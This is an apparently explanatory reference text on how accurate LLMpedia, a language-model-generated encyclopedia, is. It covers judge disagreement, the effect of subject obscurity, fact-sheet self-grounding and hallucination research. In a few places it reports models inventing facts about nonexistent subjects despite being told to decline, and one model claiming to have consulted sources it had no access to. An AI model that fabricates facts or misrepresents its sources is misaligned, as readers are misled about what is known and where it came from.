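The first term cannot exceed 1.2%, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from *m* and *s*. The best result the larger sample could have given for *m* is that the annotator agreed with all 33 insufficient verdicts. Even then, if the judge missed a contradiction in 8.7% of such verdicts, there would be a 5% chance of drawing 33 without a miss (0.913³³ ≈ 0.05). The 95% upper limit on *m* would therefore be 8.7%, which would add 30.5% × 8.7%, or about 2.7 points, and bring the false rate to as much as 3.9%. Any missed contradiction among those 33 verdicts would raise the limit further.

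By the same calculation, the supported verdicts could add up to 5.9 more points. These are upper limits, and the real error rates could be far lower. They also assume that the one annotator, whose work nobody checked, made no mistakes. But the sample is too small to confirm a false rate as low as 1.2%. If an annotator read a larger random sample of 300 insufficient verdicts and found no contradictions, the limit on *m* would fall to about 1%, which would add only 0.3 points. The 254 refuted verdicts are few enough for someone to read them all.

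### Two judges on the same claims

Replacing the judge can change the results as much as rewriting its instructions. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, studied Reddit Answers, a search feature that uses a language model to summarize Reddit discussions. They split its answers into atomic claims and checked 2,000 of them with both MiniCheck, a model built to compare claims with texts, and OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o-mini. Both models looked for support in the comments each answer quoted, other comments it listed as sources, and similar unused comments from the same discussions.

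MiniCheck found no support anywhere for 28.8% of the claims, while GPT-4o-mini found none for 11.0%. 8.7% of the claims were unsupported according to both, and 31.1% according to at least one, so MiniCheck also rejected most of the claims that GPT-4o-mini rejected. The verifiers had only two labels, so these figures combine contradicted claims with unverifiable ones. Even this combined total, which stayed fairly steady for LLMpedia, can therefore more than double when the judge changes.

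The verifiers' agreement also depended on the evidence. It was 0.42 for quoted comments but only 0.09, close to chance, for comments that the answer had not used. FEVER's annotators reached 0.68 on the same scale. Quoted comments tend to address the claim directly. The unused ones were only similar in meaning, so the verifiers more often had to decide whether a loosely related remark counted as support. LLMpedia's judge has to make much the same decision when it checks a general article about a subject for one detail.

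Goyal and colleagues did not treat either rate as the true one and put more trust in comparisons between topics. Answers about finance had the highest unsupported rate under both verifiers, at 37.5% with MiniCheck and 13.5% with GPT-4o-mini. Grokipedia likewise had the higher false rate in both versions of the LLMpedia paper, although its rate fell from 20.3% to 1.8%.

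## Why obscure subjects bring more unverifiable claims

LLMpedia grew outward from one article on Vannevar Bush, so a subject's hop, the number of links between it and Bush, roughly indicates how obscure it is. Only 58 subjects are at hop 1. The conference article discussed earlier is at hop 4, and 191,364 subjects are at hop 6, the furthest hop in the run. The measure is rough because a famous subject unrelated to Bush can also be several links away.

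In the revised paper, Saeed and Razniewski report that the share of GPT-5-mini's claims that are unverifiable rises from 4% at hop 1 to 43% at hop 6, while the share that are false stays at or below 2%. The rates for the random sample (68.4% true, 1.2% false and 30.5% unverifiable) mostly reflect the outer hops, because about 96% of all subjects are at hop 4 or beyond.

| Subjects | Version | Coverage | True | False | Unverifiable |
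|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hop 1 | Revised | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Hop 3 | Revised | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| Hop 6 | Revised | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Absent from Wikipedia (web evidence) | Revised | 71.8% | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |
| Hop 1 | First | 100% | 95.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Hop 3 | First | 84.5% | 84.2% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Hop 5 and beyond | First | 60.0% | 73.2% | 8.8% | 18.1% |
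| Absent from Wikipedia (web evidence) | First | 75.7% | 63.2% | 11.9% | 24.9% |

In both versions, the share of supported claims fell with distance from Bush, but the versions differ in what replaced them. In the first version, the false rate also rose, from 4.0% to 8.8%. The judge may have caused this rise if it sometimes treated an omission as a contradiction, because that error could occur more often at the outer hops, where 26.9% of claims were without support, compared with 5.0% closer to Bush.

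The flat false rate in the revised version is also uncertain. The hop 1 figures come from only ten articles, or about a hundred claims, so a single verdict changes a rate by about one percentage point. The check against a human annotator also could not rule out that the judge missed a contradiction in up to 8.7% of its "insufficient" verdicts. Missed contradictions at that rate would add 0.3 points to the false rate at hop 1 and 3.7 points at hop 6, so the rate would double from about 2.3% at hop 1 to 4.7% at hop 6.

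DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B show a similar decline. Saeed and Razniewski compared about 120,000 subjects from each model's run and found that only 7.3% of the combined list appeared in all three. On a sample of these shared subjects, the revised true rates were 88.6% for GPT-5-mini, 85.8% for DeepSeek and 79.1% for Llama. On samples from each model's own list, which contain more obscure subjects, the rates were 78.6%, 77.6% and 64.5%. Precision fell by at most 1.1 points, so nearly all of the decline came from a rise in unverifiable claims. In the first version, precision fell more, by 2.8 points for GPT-5-mini and 7.2 for Llama.

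### Subjects without evidence

All these rates leave out subjects without evidence, and 43.3% of the subjects in the random sample had no Wikipedia article. A reader who checks a random LLMpedia article against Wikipedia will often find no article on the subject, which leaves every claim unverifiable for that reader.

Wikipedia covers 56.7% of the subjects and supports 68.4% of the claims about them, which is 39% of all claims when those about the missing subjects are counted. About 61% are unverifiable from Wikipedia alone. Web evidence makes some of these verifiable, because the software found usable pages for 71.8% of the subjects that Wikipedia lacks.

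| Random sample | Supported | False | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only subjects with a Wikipedia article | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| All subjects, checked against Wikipedia | 39% | 0.7% | 61% |
| All subjects, with web pages where Wikipedia has no article | 57% | 0.9% | 42% |

The last row is probably the fairest single summary of what Saeed and Razniewski's evidence can show about GPT-5-mini's encyclopedia as a whole. Claims still count as unverifiable there if the software found no usable page, although a more thorough search might settle some of them.

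### Thinner Wikipedia articles

Saeed and Razniewski attribute the decline at the outer hops to scarcer evidence rather than more hallucination. They cite the share of subjects with a Wikipedia article, which falls from 100% at hop 1 to 51% at hop 6. But subjects without an article are excluded from the calculation, so falling coverage can't by itself raise the unverifiable rate. The subjects that do have articles must also differ in some way between the inner and outer hops.

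Wikipedia articles on obscure subjects are likely to be shorter, which leaves less evidence to check claims against. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) built a test of model knowledge around 10,000 randomly chosen Wikipedia articles. Their median length was only 311 words, even after articles of fewer than 2,000 characters were excluded. That is about a third of the length of an average GPT-5-mini article, so many correct details will have nothing to match. By contrast, the Wikipedia articles for the thousand heavily edited titles averaged 4,105 words, and the unverifiable rate was 13.3%.

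LLMpedia's instructions may make the problem worse by setting a target length, 716 words by default, regardless of how much the model can recall. A model that can recall only five facts about a village must still write about 700 words, which it can do only by repeating itself, being vague or adding details it has no good basis for. Thin evidence and padding would both raise the unverifiable rate at the outer hops, so the rise alone doesn't show which is responsible.

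Differences between models suggest that the available evidence is only part of the explanation. On the shared subjects, claims from all three models were checked against the same Wikipedia articles, yet Llama's true rate was 9.5 points below GPT-5-mini's. Llama may have chosen more peripheral facts, but it may also have made up more claims.

Another result supports thin evidence as an explanation. Giordano and Razniewski asked models to list facts about a subject and checked them against its Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. They measured a subject's popularity by the number of statements about it in Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database. The evidence supported 79.2% of GPT-5.4's facts about the most popular subjects and 75.7% of those about the least popular, a gap of only 3.5 points. The gap was larger for DeepSeek V3.2, at 63.0% against 51.2%. The models could write a shorter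 list when they had fewer facts to give, so the test involved much less pressure to pad.

A cleaner test would keep LLMpedia's articles the same and shorten only the evidence. Researchers could check the same claims from GPT-5-mini's articles on well-known subjects against Wikipedia articles cut to 300 words. If the unverifiable rate rose from 4% to around 40%, limited evidence would be enough to explain the results at hop 6.

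### What the rates imply about accuracy

A small model, made for this reference and not taken from the LLMpedia papers, helps to show how much the rates reveal. Suppose that a share *t* of claims is true, and that the evidence addresses a share *s* of claims whatever their truth. If the evidence is correct and the judge makes no mistakes, then:

- True rate = *s* × *t*
- False rate = *s* × (1 − *t*)
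- Unverifiable rate = 1 − *s*

In the random sample, *s* is about 70% and *t* is about 98%. *s* is 96% at hop 1 but only 57% at hop 6, while *t* is 98% at both. On these assumptions, GPT-5-mini is equally accurate about famous and obscure subjects, and the only difference is that obscure subjects have less evidence available. This is essentially Saeed and Razniewski's interpretation.

Even in this model, accuracy can fall while the false rate stays steady. If *t* stayed the same while *s* fell, the false rate should fall too, because the judge would catch fewer errors. Instead, the false rate rose from 0.6% at hop 3 to 1.0% at hop 6, which implies that the share of false claims rose from 0.7% to 1.8%. Hop 1, with an implied share of 2.1%, does not fit that trend.

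The assumption that the evidence covers true and false claims equally often is weak. Sources often contradict a wrong date but rarely an invented anecdote. A true detail is more likely to appear in the evidence, because the model probably learned it from a published text, and the evidence may include that text or a similar one.

Let *s*₁ be the share of true claims that the evidence addresses and *s*₂ the share of false ones. The true rate is now *s*₁ × *t*, and the false rate is *s*₂ × (1 − *t*). There are three unknowns but only two independent measurements, because the true, false and unverifiable rates add up to 100%. If the evidence addresses 70% of false claims, the measured false rate of 1.2% means that 1.7% of all claims are false. If it addresses 10% of them, 12% of all claims are false, and if it addresses 5%, 24% are.

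The same uncertainty can be expressed in terms of how many unverifiable claims are false. The actual false rate is the measured false rate plus the product of the unverifiable rate and the share of unverifiable claims that are false.

| Share of unverifiable claims that are false | False in the world, hop 1 | False in the world, random sample | False in the world, hop 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
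| 50% | 4.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% |
| 100% | 6.0% | 31.7% | 44.0% |

The 3% row shows the case where unverifiable claims are about as accurate as those the judge could decide, which had an average precision of 97.1%. In that case, obscurity makes almost no difference to accuracy. The published rates are also compatible with half of the unverifiable claims being false, in which case an article at hop 6 would contain more than five times as many falsehoods as one at hop 1.

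### Unrecorded knowledge or plausible invention

In the companion paper, Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge that they can't tell from their evidence whether these claims are obscure knowledge or plausible hallucination. Other results narrow the possibilities somewhat.

LLMpedia's claims about subjects absent from Wikipedia show some evidence of real knowledge. None of these claims could be verified with Wikipedia alone, but where the software found web pages, the pages supported 57.6% of the claims and contradicted 0.6%. Some of the remaining 41.8% were probably unverifiable because of the limits of the web search. Even for the thousand heavily edited titles, 23.0% of LLMpedia's claims were unverifiable using web pages, compared with 13.3% using Wikipedia.

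LLMpedia's limit of three web pages per subject is very low. Giordano and Razniewski estimated that 20 web documents contain only 41% of the information in 200. They also gave their checker facts that another model had extracted from the checker's own web texts. The checker confirmed only 56.2% of them, mostly because it retrieved the wrong passages or the extracted facts were noisy or off topic. A documented fact can therefore easily be labeled unverifiable.

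GPTKB, a related project by some of the same researchers, gives an idea of what a more thorough check by people finds. It collects a model's knowledge as short three-part statements, such as "Europe, has major city, Munich". *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 100 million of these from GPT-4.1. In a manual check of 100 statements, 75% were correct, 14% were incorrect, and the rest were undecidable, mostly because parts of them made no sense.

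Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, repeated the exercise with GPT-5.1 and took more care to distinguish subjects with the same name. One author compared 200 facts with web sources and labeled 94.5% true, 2.5% plausible, 1.0% implausible and 2.0% false. "Plausible" meant that a fact was consistent with the sources but not stated in any of them. A second annotator, who labeled half of the sample, found 90% true and 1% false. Web sources also confirmed the existence of 90.5% of the obscure subjects missing from Wikidata, while 4.6% had no supporting evidence.

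These figures suggest that a thorough search would confirm many of LLMpedia's unverifiable claims. But GPT-5.1 is stronger than GPT-5-mini, and short facts are often more basic than the details in an article. In a separate manual comparison, Hu and colleagues labeled 83.5% of GPT-5.1's facts true and 70.5% of GPT-5-mini's. They did that comparison without descriptions of the subjects, which may explain why GPT-5.1 scored lower than in the main check. The 29.5% of GPT-5-mini's facts that they did not label true are therefore not necessarily errors.

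In the GPTKB results, 11 of the 200 facts from GPT-5.1 were not labeled true, and six of those were implausible or false. Eleven facts are too few for an estimate, but they fit the idea that once a good search has removed the claims that can be confirmed, the remaining ones are more doubtful on average.

GPTKB's automated checks were no better than LLMpedia's at distinguishing false claims from claims that the sources don't address. When Hu and colleagues compared three judges, each labeled between 76% and 84% of the facts true. Llama 4 Scout, which searched with fixed query templates, labeled 19.9% false and none plausible. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote their own queries, labeled less than 2% false and between 11% and 20% plausible. As in the two versions of LLMpedia, the share of supported claims was fairly stable, but how the rest were divided depended on the method.

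There is also direct evidence that models invent facts. Giordano and Razniewski made a list of 100 subjects that do not exist, including the "Valdora Strait" and the "U-Bahn Dresden" (Dresden has no underground railway). They told the models to return an empty list for any subject they didn't know. GPT-5.4 still produced 213 facts about 22 of the subjects, DeepSeek V3.2 produced 1,944 about 43, and Llama 4 Scout produced 617 about 91. LLMpedia does not give models the option to return nothing once a subject passes its filters, because the next step is to write a full article.

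When a subject is real but obscure, a model may get a fact wrong because it never stored the fact or because it can't retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to find out which. A fact counted as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the text that came before it on the original page. It counted as known only if the model also correctly answered four questions about it, two in each direction, such as where Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

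GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they could not reliably recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. Rarity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. It could directly recall 84.6% of the encoded facts from the popular pages, but only 63.3% of those from the obscure ones. Earlier researchers had usually attributed poor performance on rare facts to a lack of storage capacity.

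Because a model's weights contain so many obscure facts, it is more believable that the model can state them correctly. But the models tested rarely declined to answer. Fewer than 5% of responses were partial, unattempted or impossible to grade, so when the models failed to recall a fact, they usually gave a wrong answer. The instructions asked only for a short answer, whereas a model writing an article can leave out what it can't recall, though a target length makes that harder. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helped most with rare facts, but Saeed and Razniewski ran GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning. The facts Calderon and colleagues tested all came from Wikipedia, however, so the results don't show how well models recall things that Wikipedia leaves out.

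*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI, gives a statistical reason to expect models to invent facts. Some facts, such as the birthday of a little-known person, follow no pattern that a model could use to work them out. If a fifth of such facts appear only once in the training text, a model should get at least about a fifth of them wrong after its initial training. Facts that appear only once are probably more common for obscure subjects. Later training often fails to correct these errors, because most tests give credit for a lucky guess but none for "I don't know".

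The web checks and GPTKB suggest that many of GPT-5-mini's unverifiable claims are true. But the share that is false could be as low as 3% only if the model were as accurate about details missing from Wikipedia as about details found there, and the work on rare facts and invented subjects gives good reason to doubt that. The false share could be anywhere from perhaps a tenth to more than half. Researchers could narrow the range by searching for each of a few hundred randomly chosen unverifiable claims, including in books and archives.

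### The comparison with MMLU

Leading models score above 90% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge. GPT-5-mini's true rate in LLMpedia is 68.4%, more than 21 points lower. Saeed and Razniewski take this gap as evidence that fixed tests overstate how reliable models are when they write freely.

MMLU scores and LLMpedia true rates measure different things. Every MMLU question has an answer key, so no answer can be unverifiable. In LLMpedia, an unverifiable claim lowers the true rate as much as a false one. GPT-5-mini's true rate is 31.7 points below 100%, and unverifiable claims account for 30.5 of those points. If 71% of those unverifiable claims are true, about 90% of all its claims are true and the gap with its MMLU score disappears.

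The gap depends little on measured errors. In the first version of the paper, the true rate was 74.7% and the gap was about 15 points. The revised version has a far lower false rate but a larger gap.

Precision is closer to a test score, and at 97.1% it is higher than the 90% MMLU figure. But that comparison would favor the model, because precision leaves out the claims that are hardest to check, and a model writing an article can choose what to state. MMLU is easier in other ways. It offers four answers, so random guessing would score 25%, and Calderon and colleagues found that models can often recognize the right answer among several options when they can't produce it unaided. The 90% also describes leading models in general, not GPT-5-mini.

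Fixed tests can measure only the knowledge their designers thought to ask about. This broader criticism holds even without the 21-point gap. Giordano and Razniewski found a weakness that a multiple-choice test would miss when they asked 20 models to list everything they knew about a subject, and none produced more than 35% of the facts in the reference texts.

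## How a model grounds an article in its own earlier statements

In self-grounding, a model first lists factual claims about a subject and then writes the article from that list. The model looks nothing up, so the list comes from the same parametric memory as the article.

Saeed and Razniewski made self-grounding an optional step in LLMpedia. In a separate experiment, it mainly reduced the share of unverifiable claims. They left it out of the run that produced GPT-5-mini's million articles, so the rates of false and unverifiable claims for those articles do not reflect its effect.

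### From a name to an article

The process starts with a name, such as "Vannevar Bush". The model returns a fact sheet with a short summary, a list of aliases and a list of predicate–object pairs. Each pair is a statement without its subject, such as "studied at: Tufts University", because every statement on the sheet is about Bush. The model also gives each pair a confidence score between 0 and 1.

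A short fact sheet for Bush might look like the following example, which is not output from LLMpedia. The facts are true, but the scores are made up.

**Summary:** American engineer who led US military research during the Second World War.
**Aliases:** V. Bush

| Predicate | Object | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| born on | March 11, 1890 | 0.98 |
| born in | Everett, Massachusetts | 0.93 |
| studied at | Tufts University | 0.95 |
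| headed | Office of Scientific Research and Development | 0.98 |
| wrote | "As We May Think" | 0.97 |
| first patent | profile tracer, a surveying device | 0.62 |

LLMpedia sets a threshold of 0.75, and only the patent falls below it. It is unclear whether the software then removes the patent, making it unavailable for the article, or leaves it on the sheet with a warning. In the first version of the paper, Saeed and Razniewski write that facts below the threshold are "flagged", while the revised version describes pairs at or above it.

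Neither version includes the instructions for the fact sheet. The printed article prompts have slots for the subject's name, the target length, the outline and an editorial stance, but none for a list of facts. The code that Saeed and Razniewski released should show how the fact sheet is produced and whether the model receives it when writing the article.

If the model turned a flagged fact into a hedged sentence, such as "Bush may have patented a surveying device", LLMpedia's judge would skip the sentence because its instructions exclude hedged language. The unverifiable rate could then fall even though the doubtful claim remained in the article.

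After the fact sheet, the model writes an outline of six or seven section headings that suit the subject. In the paper's example, the outline for Bush has sections on his youth and studies, his work as an engineer, his role in wartime research, his essay "As We May Think", the National Science Foundation and his legacy. Finally, the model writes the whole article in one pass. It must use every heading exactly as written, in the same order, and may not add any.

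These rules make it hard for an article to stay within its fact sheet. The outline above has a section titled "National Science Foundation", but the sheet contains nothing about it, so the model would have to find material for that section elsewhere. The instructions also call for 15 to 30 different links in an article on a lesser-known subject and 50 to 100 for a famous one, with at least three to five in every sentence, and they allow links only to proper names. In the comparison of the three model families, GPT-5-mini's articles contained about 71 links each, and six pairs can't supply that many names. Unless the unpublished instructions forbid additions, many of the article's claims will come from elsewhere in the model's memory.

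LLMpedia also uses the figure 0.75 for links, which is easy to confuse with its use in the fact sheet. In a variant that Saeed and Razniewski call the calibrated prompt, the model writes a score next to each link, and links below 0.75 do not lead to new articles. The score measures how closely the linked name is related to the subject, so a sentence could link Bush to a close colleague with a score of 0.97 and still be wrong about what the two of them did.

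### Why a fact sheet might help

At least three mechanisms could explain why articles written from a fact sheet contain fewer unverifiable claims, and more than one could apply.

The simplest explanation is selection. A model that has to list facts and score them may write down the best-known ones, such as where Bush was born and which agency he headed. The article then repeats those facts and has less room for a doubtful anecdote about his student days. This lowers the unverifiable rate without making any individual fact more accurate, because the best-known facts are also the most likely to appear in Wikipedia.

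Researchers could test this by having the model score every claim in articles written without a fact sheet, then deleting the low-scoring claims. If the unverifiable rate fell as far as it does with a fact sheet, selection alone could explain the improvement.

The second mechanism is recall. A language model chooses each word based on all the text before it, including text it has just written. Once the name of Bush's wartime agency is on the page, the names of people who worked there become more likely to follow. This is plausible because Calderon and colleagues found that models have stored many facts they can't reliably recall, and a fact sheet might supply the missing cue.

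If recall matters, an article written from a fact sheet should contain supported claims that appear neither on the sheet nor in an article of the same length written without one. A control group could use an equally long fact sheet about a different engineer, to separate the effect of relevant facts from the effect of having more text to start from.

The third is coherence, the one Saeed and Razniewski mention. They introduced the fact sheet to anchor the article and reduce drift between sections. Without a shared sheet, one section might say that Bush left Tufts in 1913 and another that he left in 1916.

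Coherence probably explains little of the improvement. LLMpedia's model writes the article in one pass, so it can already draw on the earlier sections when it writes the later ones. Drift between sections should be a bigger problem in systems that write each section separately. If two sections give different years for the same event, at least one is wrong, so drift should mostly produce false claims, whereas the fact sheet mainly reduced unverifiable ones. A direct test would count contradictions between sections with and without a fact sheet, and check whether single-section articles benefit just as much.

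### Writing first and answering second

The idea of having a model write down what it knows before it answers is older than LLMpedia. In *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, Sun and colleagues (2022) had models recite a relevant passage from memory and then use it to answer a question. The model could also recite several passages and take the most common answer. The method improved results on several sets of trivia and encyclopedia questions. In *Generate Rather than Retrieve*, Yu and colleagues (2022) had a model write whole background documents, which a second model then read to find the answer. This method got 71.6% of the questions in TriviaQA exactly right, 4 points more than a leading system of the time that retrieved real documents.

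Those models are long out of date, and both studies measured short answers to questions the models hadn't chosen. The studies found that self-written text can help a model answer, which fits the recall explanation. Neither tested what happens when a model also chooses which facts to state, as it does in an encyclopedia article.

A more recent version comes from one of LLMpedia's authors. He and Razniewski, in *Combining Self-Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Divide-and-Conquer*, entered a 2025 competition in which teams extracted facts from the same small model, Qwen3-8B, without retrieval or further training. For most types of fact, their system made two requests. The first asked for a description, such as one of Apple with a focus on its stock exchange listings. The second supplied that description and asked which exchanges Apple trades on, and the model answered "NASDAQ". (They call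 this Self-RAG, after an earlier method that does retrieve outside documents.)

The organizers scored answers against a key. Precision was the share of the system's answers that were right, and recall was the share of the right answers that it found. Precision rose from the organizers' baseline of 0.227 to 0.523, while recall rose only from 0.435 to 0.459. F1, which combines the two, rose from 0.212 to 0.405.

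The large gain in precision looks more like the result of selection than of better memory, because the system gave fewer wrong answers without finding many more right ones. If the descriptions had helped the model remember more, recall should have risen too. But the descriptions may not have caused the gain, since the system differed from the baseline in other ways.

One of the differences stands out in the results for each type of fact:

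| Type of fact | Could answer "none" if uncertain | Baseline F1 | He and Razniewski's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock exchanges a company trades on | Yes | 0.167 | 0.506 |
| City where a person died | Yes | 0.080 | 0.410 |
| Countries that border a country | Yes | 0.703 | 0.865 |
| Area | No | 0.240 | 0.310 |
| Capacity | No | 0.040 | 0.110 |

All five used a description, but the three that allowed the answer "none" gained between 0.16 and 0.34, while the two that required a number gained 0.07 each. "None" was also the correct answer for some companies, people and countries, as it is for anyone still alive. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from letting the model decline. A run with the same second request but no description would have shown how much the descriptions added.

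Clay, Jiménez-Ruiz and Madhyastha, in *Noise or Nuance*, came closer to that test. They used the same competition and model, with 100 questions from the training data. When they had the model write facts about the subject and placed these before the question, precision went from 0.096 to 0.097 and recall from 0.320 to 0.338. With only 100 questions, changes that small could be chance.

When Clay and colleagues replaced the self-written facts with one sentence about the kind of answer required, such as a list of countries, F1 rose from 0.152 to 0.183. When the model retried answers it had rejected, adding the facts lowered F1 from 0.148 to 0.136. They suggest that the facts acted as noise when placed alongside earlier wrong answers.

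Their largest gain came from having the same model rate each of its answers from 0 to 100 three times, then discarding answers with an average below 50. Precision rose from 0.101 to 0.438, while recall fell only from 0.310 to 0.305. This filtering is similar to applying a confidence threshold to a fact sheet, and the evidence that it improves precision is much stronger than the evidence that adding facts improves recall.

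However, some of that gain probably came from removing extraction errors. The software used a language model to pull answers out of the raw output whenever a simple text-matching rule found nothing. Using the rule alone raised precision to 0.268 without any rating, so many of the answers that the filter removed may have been badly extracted text rather than mistaken beliefs.

The part of He and Razniewski's system that handled award winners provides better evidence for recall. Describing an award first and then asking for its winners gave an F1 of only 0.037. Asking separately about each decade and nationality, along with several general requests for the full list, raised this to 0.176. The narrower questions brought out some winners that a single request might have missed, which suggests that a specific cue can bring out a stored fact when a general fact sheet may not. The test covered only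 ten awards, though, and the same approach made results worse for stock exchanges and borders.

Step-by-step reasoning works in a similar way, because the model writes intermediate text before it answers. Calderon and colleagues found that this reasoning helped most with rare facts, but in the first version of LLMpedia, a larger reasoning budget lowered precision. The effect may depend on what the model uses the extra text for. A question about a rare fact has a definite answer, while an article gives the model many opportunities to add details, which could explain the difference.

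### Checking a draft against the model's own answers

Other methods reverse the order. The model writes first, and then the software uses further answers from the same model to look for mistakes.

The best-known example is Chain-of-Verification, from Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. It has four steps:

1. The model writes a draft.
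2. It writes questions that would check the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It revises the draft in light of the answers.

One test of this method used requests for lists, such as politicians born in a particular city. With a 65-billion-parameter Llama model, precision rose from 0.17 to 0.36. The average number of wrong names per list fell by about three quarters, from 2.95 to 0.68, but the average number of right names also fell by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.38. The method again works by selection, so an encyclopedia that used it would lose some true facts along with the false ones.

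Checking a draft with separate questions works because a model can be better at answering a narrow question than at producing a list. Only about 17% of the names in the original lists were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. What the model can see when it answers also matters. In a version that kept the draft in view, precision reached only 0.29, presumably because the model tended to repeat what it had already written.

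LLMpedia does not check its fact sheet in a separate step, as Chain-of-Verification does. The model generates its confidence scores in the same output as the facts, so it has already written a birthplace when it scores it. A closer equivalent of Chain-of-Verification would be to ask the model "Where was Vannevar Bush born?" in a fresh request and remove the birthplace from the fact sheet if the answers differed.

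Another approach is to ask the model for the same thing several times. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) generated multiple versions of a biography and compared them, on the assumption that facts the model learned in training would recur while invented ones would vary. For fact sheets, this could mean generating five and keeping only the pairs that appear on at least three. LLMpedia generates each article once at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely word. Repeating the request at that setting would produce much the same sheet, so the comparison would need a higher temperature.

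Clay and colleagues also tried a consistency filter, which kept an answer only if it appeared at least twice. When ordinary software counted the answers, precision was 0.098, no better than the 0.101 without a filter. Precision rose to 0.147 when a language model grouped the answers, perhaps because it could treat "NYC" and "New York City" as the same answer. Recall also rose, from 0.310 to 0.341. Removing answers cannot raise recall, so the language model probably added new ones while grouping.

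This modest result is consistent with a 2024 analysis by Kamoi and colleagues, which found that models typically don't correct themselves well without outside feedback (cited in Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026, *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*). Chain-of-Verification did help on lists, but lists are easy to split into separate questions. A sentence about why Bush's ideas appealed to later computer scientists is much harder to check that way.

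### How much a confidence score says

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, 80% of the facts with a score of 0.80 should be true. The first version of the LLMpedia paper calls the fact sheet's scores calibrated but reports no test of this.

Even if the scores were perfectly calibrated, some false facts would pass the threshold. The expected number of false facts on a sheet would be the sum of (1 − score) over all its facts. For the five pairs about Bush that pass the threshold, this is 0.02 + 0.07 + 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.19, or about one false fact for every five such sheets. For an obscure village with five facts at 0.80 each, all above the threshold of 0.75, it is 1.0, or an average of one false fact per sheet.

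The results are worse if the model is overconfident. If facts with a score of 0.80 are true only 60% of the time, the village's sheet would contain two false facts on average, and the threshold would not remove them.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that the confidence stated by models trained with human feedback is often better calibrated than the probabilities they assign to their own words. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong and colleagues, 2023) found that models tend to be overconfident when they state their confidence as a figure. These findings are compatible, since stated confidence can be better calibrated than word probabilities and still be too high.

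Vazhentsev and colleagues studied a wider range of signals, testing 18 methods on nine sets of claims with three models. None of the main methods had access to outside sources. In one method, the model stated how likely a claim was to be true, after ten worked examples and some step-by-step reasoning. Others used the probabilities of the words in the claim, or the model's internal representations, which are the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Methods based on internal representations often did better than those based on word probabilities.

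Their own method, INTRA, uses the internal numbers from the middle third of the model's layers. For each layer, it takes a weighted average of the numbers for all the words, and a simple classifier turns this average into a probability that the claim is true. A formula then combines the layers' probabilities into one score. The classifiers learn from claims already labeled true or false.

In principle, a score like this could replace the confidence figures on a fact sheet. Vazhentsev and colleagues also mention earlier evidence that a model may encode the correct answer internally even when it writes a wrong one, and a stated confidence figure could miss those cases. But the method needs access to a model's internal numbers, which OpenAI doesn't provide for GPT-5-mini. It would be easier to try with the Llama and DeepSeek models that LLMpedia also uses, because their weights are public. Such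 classifiers often get worse on material unlike their training examples, so somebody would have to test them on facts about obscure subjects before relying on them.

### When the first statement is wrong

The process uses no outside information at any stage, so a model that has learned something false can put it on the fact sheet and then repeat it in the article. Suppose the sheet gave Bush's birthplace as Chelsea, the city next to Everett, with a confidence of 0.93. The infobox, the opening and the section on his early life would probably all give Chelsea. Without a fact sheet, one of them might have given Everett, and an attentive reader would have noticed the contradiction. By making an article more consistent, a fact sheet can therefore make its errors harder to spot.

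A false statement can also lead to more false statements. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang et al., 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on questions such as whether a number is prime. The models often gave a wrong answer and then made further false claims to justify it. When shown those claims separately, ChatGPT recognized 67% of them as wrong and GPT-4 87%. The models could reject most of the claims but made them anyway because of what they had already written. An article that begins from Chelsea could similarly go on to name a school there.

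The models in that study are old, but He and Razniewski found something similar in 2025. They examined 25 answers scored as wrong from the part of their system that writes descriptions first, five for each type of fact. In 24 cases, the description was already false, incomplete or otherwise inadequate. The remaining answer was correct but was rejected for using "Ivory Coast" instead of "Côte d'Ivoire". The second request added no errors of its own and only extracted what the description contained. Because the sample included only answers scored as wrong, it doesn't show how often descriptions contain errors, but it does show that the later step didn't correct them.

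For example, the model gave the area of Hopen, an island in the Arctic archipelago of Svalbard, as 1,600 square kilometers, which is 34 times the true figure of 47. Its written reasoning included the phrases "From what I can find" and "the consensus is 1,600", although the model had no access to any source. On a fact sheet, the figure might well have come with a high confidence score.

Asking for more facts can make the problem worse. He and Razniewski examined the model's answers about the Max Planck Medal, a physics award. For the decades before 1990, between half and all of the names were real winners, though often from the wrong decade. For the 1990s onward, the model named physicists such as John Bardeen and Steven Weinberg, but none of them had ever won the medal. For the 1950s, its reasoning contained 47 self-corrections and a statement that it was not certain, but its answer gave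 four names with no sign of doubt.

A fact sheet with an entry for awards could produce the same kind of error by pairing a famous physicist with a real prize the physicist never won. The claim would look reasonable, and the article could build on that detail. If Wikipedia's article on the physicist didn't list every award, the judge would also have to mark the claim unverifiable.

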